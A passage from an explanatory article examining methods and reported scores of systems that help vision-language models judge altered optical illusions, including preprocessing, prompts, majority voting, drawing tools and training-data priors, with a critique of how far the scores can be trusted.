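- **Alignment.** In the Poggendorff illusion, a bar hides the middle of a slanted line and makes its two ends look out of line. The software fits a straight line to one end and extends it across the bar.
- **Parallel columns.** It draws ten vertical red lines for comparison.

A prompt then explains what to look for, such as the ring, and the model answers five times. The majority decides.

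These treatments make a hard comparison easy by doing much of it in software. Once the software has isolated two discs and laid one over the other, the model only has to notice a ring. Wang and Wang report that Task I forbade pipelines that settle the answer by measurement, and Zha and colleagues argue that theirs complies because the model still makes the final judgement. Whether or not it complies, 90.48% is a score for the model and the software together, and should not be quoted as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 on its own is not fooled by illusions.

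For the Müller-Lyer lines, image processing brought no significant gain, so the team used only a prompt, which names the illusion and includes the instruction "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic". This sets a threshold to suit one set of images. The prompt also labels every such figure an illusion, including the altered ones, and this kind of statement made models in Ullman's tests misreport altered figures. The final results still show a preference for "equal", with error rates of 1.4% on originals and 17.6% on altered images.

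Zha and colleagues call image processing the core of their gains. On the official test, their basic version scored 56.67%. Better image processing raised the score to 73.10%, and the new prompts and voting raised it to 90.48%, a slightly larger gain. That second gain may also reflect a change of model, because the team moved from GLM-4.6V to Claude during development and doesn't state which model produced the earlier scores.

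Voting probably accounts for little of it. If each answer to an image is right with probability $p$, and the answers are independent, the majority of five is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

For $p=0.7$ this is 0.84, but for $p=0.3$ it is 0.16. Voting helps on images where the model is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong, so it makes a frequent recall error more frequent. Zha and colleagues measured a gain of 3.4 points from five votes and almost no further gain from nine.

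### How far the 98% can be trusted

The highest score in the paper by Zha and colleagues is 98.41%, or 62 of 63 images. These images are a tenth of the test set, and people labelled them by hand for the experiments. The basic version of the system scored 77.77% on this subset and 56.67% on the full test. With 63 randomly chosen images, the standard error is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. The subset may have been easier, its labels may differ from the official ones, or the two scores may weight original and altered images differently. Some alterations are so small that people could reasonably disagree about how to label the images, and a score based on the team's own annotation doesn't show which labels are correct.

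The simpler methods may also have been tested on fewer images than the full system. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% when asked directly, 68.63% with written step-by-step reasoning, and 74.51% with ordinary sharpening and contrast enhancement. Zha and colleagues report 63 images for each method, but no whole number of images out of 63 gives those percentages. They match 32, 35 and 38 out of 51. If the simpler methods ran on 51 images, the full system's 35.66-point advantage over asking directly comes from comparing different sets of images. The gap is so large that some advantage probably remains, but the simpler methods differ from each other by only three or six images, which is too few to rank them.

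The system also depends on identifying the type of illusion from keywords in the question. Its keyword rules worked perfectly on the competition's standard questions, but "Which line is longer?" contains none of the keywords for length. A user who asked it would get the general treatment, with a grid and extra contrast, instead of the Müller-Lyer prompt. Zha and colleagues developed the treatments on 90 validation images from the same competition, using suggestions from three leading models, and set details such as which shades count as orange. They acknowledge that these settings may not suit other models or unfamiliar illusions.

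The right image processing depends on the type of illusion. According to *SemVink*, models that almost never found text or objects hidden in a scene found them over 99% of the time when the researchers shrank the image to between 32 and 128 pixels. The paper suggests that fine detail distracts models from the overall shape. Shrinking would be a poor choice for Müller-Lyer lines, because reducing a picture from 896 pixels wide to 64 would cut a 50-pixel difference between two lines to less than 4 pixels.

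Image processing can cause errors even on the type of picture it suits. Rostamkhani and colleagues note that the blurring that helped GPT-4o find hidden subjects also turned some of its correct answers into wrong ones. None of the three Task I papers reports how its method affects answers about ordinary photographs and diagrams, which make up nearly everything a user would send. Suppose that 1% of images are illusions, and that a treatment corrects the answers for 30% of those but spoils the answers for 1% of the rest. Over 10,000 images, it would correct 30 answers and spoil 99.

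### Tools for drawing, cropping and comparing

Wang and Wang let the model choose how to process each image. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview, their main model, tools to draw lines, boxes and circles, crop a region, and place two crops side by side. Each call produced a new copy of the image and kept the earlier ones, so the model could return to any of them. It could take up to ten rounds before answering. The prompt still sorted questions into seven categories and recommended a sequence of steps for each, so this system also depends on identifying what is being asked. The steps are more general, though. The same instructions worked for the validation images, which had bands of colour stacked vertically, and the test images, which had them side by side.

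For Task II, the model could also sample colours, separate colour channels, blur the picture and overlay a grid. Wang and Wang came third in that task. The winning entry, *Edit, Crop, and Prompt* by Jingwei Bao and Yunhui Deng, processed the images first. It is also in the published proceedings, CVF's *The 5th DataCV Workshop and Challenge* (2026).

The model sometimes answered wrongly even after producing good evidence. For the Hering illusion, it had to judge whether two lines were straight. It usually drew a perfectly straight reference line in the right place and cropped the picture around it. In altered versions, the line being judged visibly curved away from the reference, but the model often still answered that it was straight. Wang and Wang conclude that the model's expectations about Hering figures overrode the evidence it had produced.

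That explanation is reasonable, but there is another. The model can draw a line at the right height by locating the target, without detecting that it bends. The annotated picture then goes through the same image encoder as the original, which may lose a gap of a few pixels that is obvious to a person. Wang and Wang give no count of these failures. A control with the same curved line and reference but without the fan of radiating lines would help separate the two explanations.

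*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, an August 2026 audit of models that crop and zoom while they reason, reports a similar weakness outside optical illusions. The crops often had no effect on the answer. The models often did only marginally better than when they answered directly, or did worse, and they used many more tokens. They also got some questions wrong that they could answer without tools.

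### The checker shadow, by measurement

A measuring tool returns a number, so the model does not have to look at the image again. For the checker shadow, the procedure could go like this (the pixel values are invented).

1. **Locate the patches.** The model marks a small area inside each of the two squares, away from their edges, and checks on a copy of the image that the marks are in the right squares.
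2. **Isolate them.** The tool crops the two areas, which removes the board, the cylinder and the shadow's edge.
3. **Average the pixels.** On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the tool finds averages of $\bar g_A=120.4$ and $\bar g_B=119.7$.
4. **Compare.** The patches count as equal if $|\bar g_A-\bar g_B|\le\tau$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. With $\tau=3$, a difference of 0.7 counts as equal.
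5. **Answer.** "The two patches are the same grey in the image, to within 3 levels out of 255, though the one outside the shadow looks darker."

In an altered version, the averages might be 120.4 and 150.2, and the same steps would give "different". The procedure works without the model knowing whether it has the famous picture or a changed copy, which wasn't true of any of the prompts or guide marks. It still compares only pixels, so it doesn't answer the question about the paint on the board.

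Whether two measured colours count as the same depends on the tolerance, which needs to be stated. Wang and Wang describe cases in which the colour tool returned #8F8F8F and #909090 (grey levels 143 and 144). The model reported the difference but called the colours effectively the same, which Wang and Wang count as a failure to draw the right conclusion. But they also report that JPEG compression can shift a region's average colour by several levels, enough to make identical patches measure as different. A one-level gap could easily be compression noise, so the model's conclusion may have been right.

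Choosing the wrong square in the first step is the more serious danger, because the tool would then return exact values for the wrong patches. Task I's ban on measurement makes sense if the aim is to test what a model can see, but a user who only wants to know whether two patches match has no reason to follow that rule.

### Training on altered images

Everything so far leaves the model as it was. Wang and Wang's suspicion about training data, that it contains almost no altered illusions, can be put as a calculation. Let $\pi$ be the share of Ebbinghaus-like pictures in which the discs are equal. Then

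$$\frac{P(\text{equal}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{unequal}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{equal})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{unequal})}.$$

If $\pi=0.99$, "unequal" is the better guess only when the visual evidence favours it by more than 99 to 1. Answering "equal" is therefore sensible when the discs differ slightly, and a model that does so has learned its training data correctly. But if one disc is twice as wide as the other, the evidence should easily exceed 99 to 1, so the imbalance in the training data can't justify answering "equal".

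Adding altered illusions until $\pi$ is about 0.5 would remove the advantage of answering from memory. Wang and Wang recommend more such images, and Sun and colleagues propose training models to reverse their answer when the relevant feature reverses. Neither team has trained a model this way. An easier first step would be to state in the prompt that half of the pictures have been altered. This would give the model the missing $\pi$ without suggesting that either answer is wrong. The VI-Probe prompt did not include this information.

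The most closely related training results come from other tasks. In Alam's experiment, training a model to count legs in simple drawings also improved its answers on the altered photographs, but about two thirds were still wrong. Mao and colleagues' training on colour illusions changed LLaVA's answers a great deal, but this doesn't show that the model compared the patches more accurately.

Training on altered figures could also create a new bias. A model trained on thousands of altered Müller-Lyer figures might learn only that the lines often differ, and start calling equal lines different, as GPT-5 did under the system prompt. Testing it on both the original and altered versions of a figure absent from the training set, such as the Ebbinghaus discs, would show whether it had learned to compare sizes.
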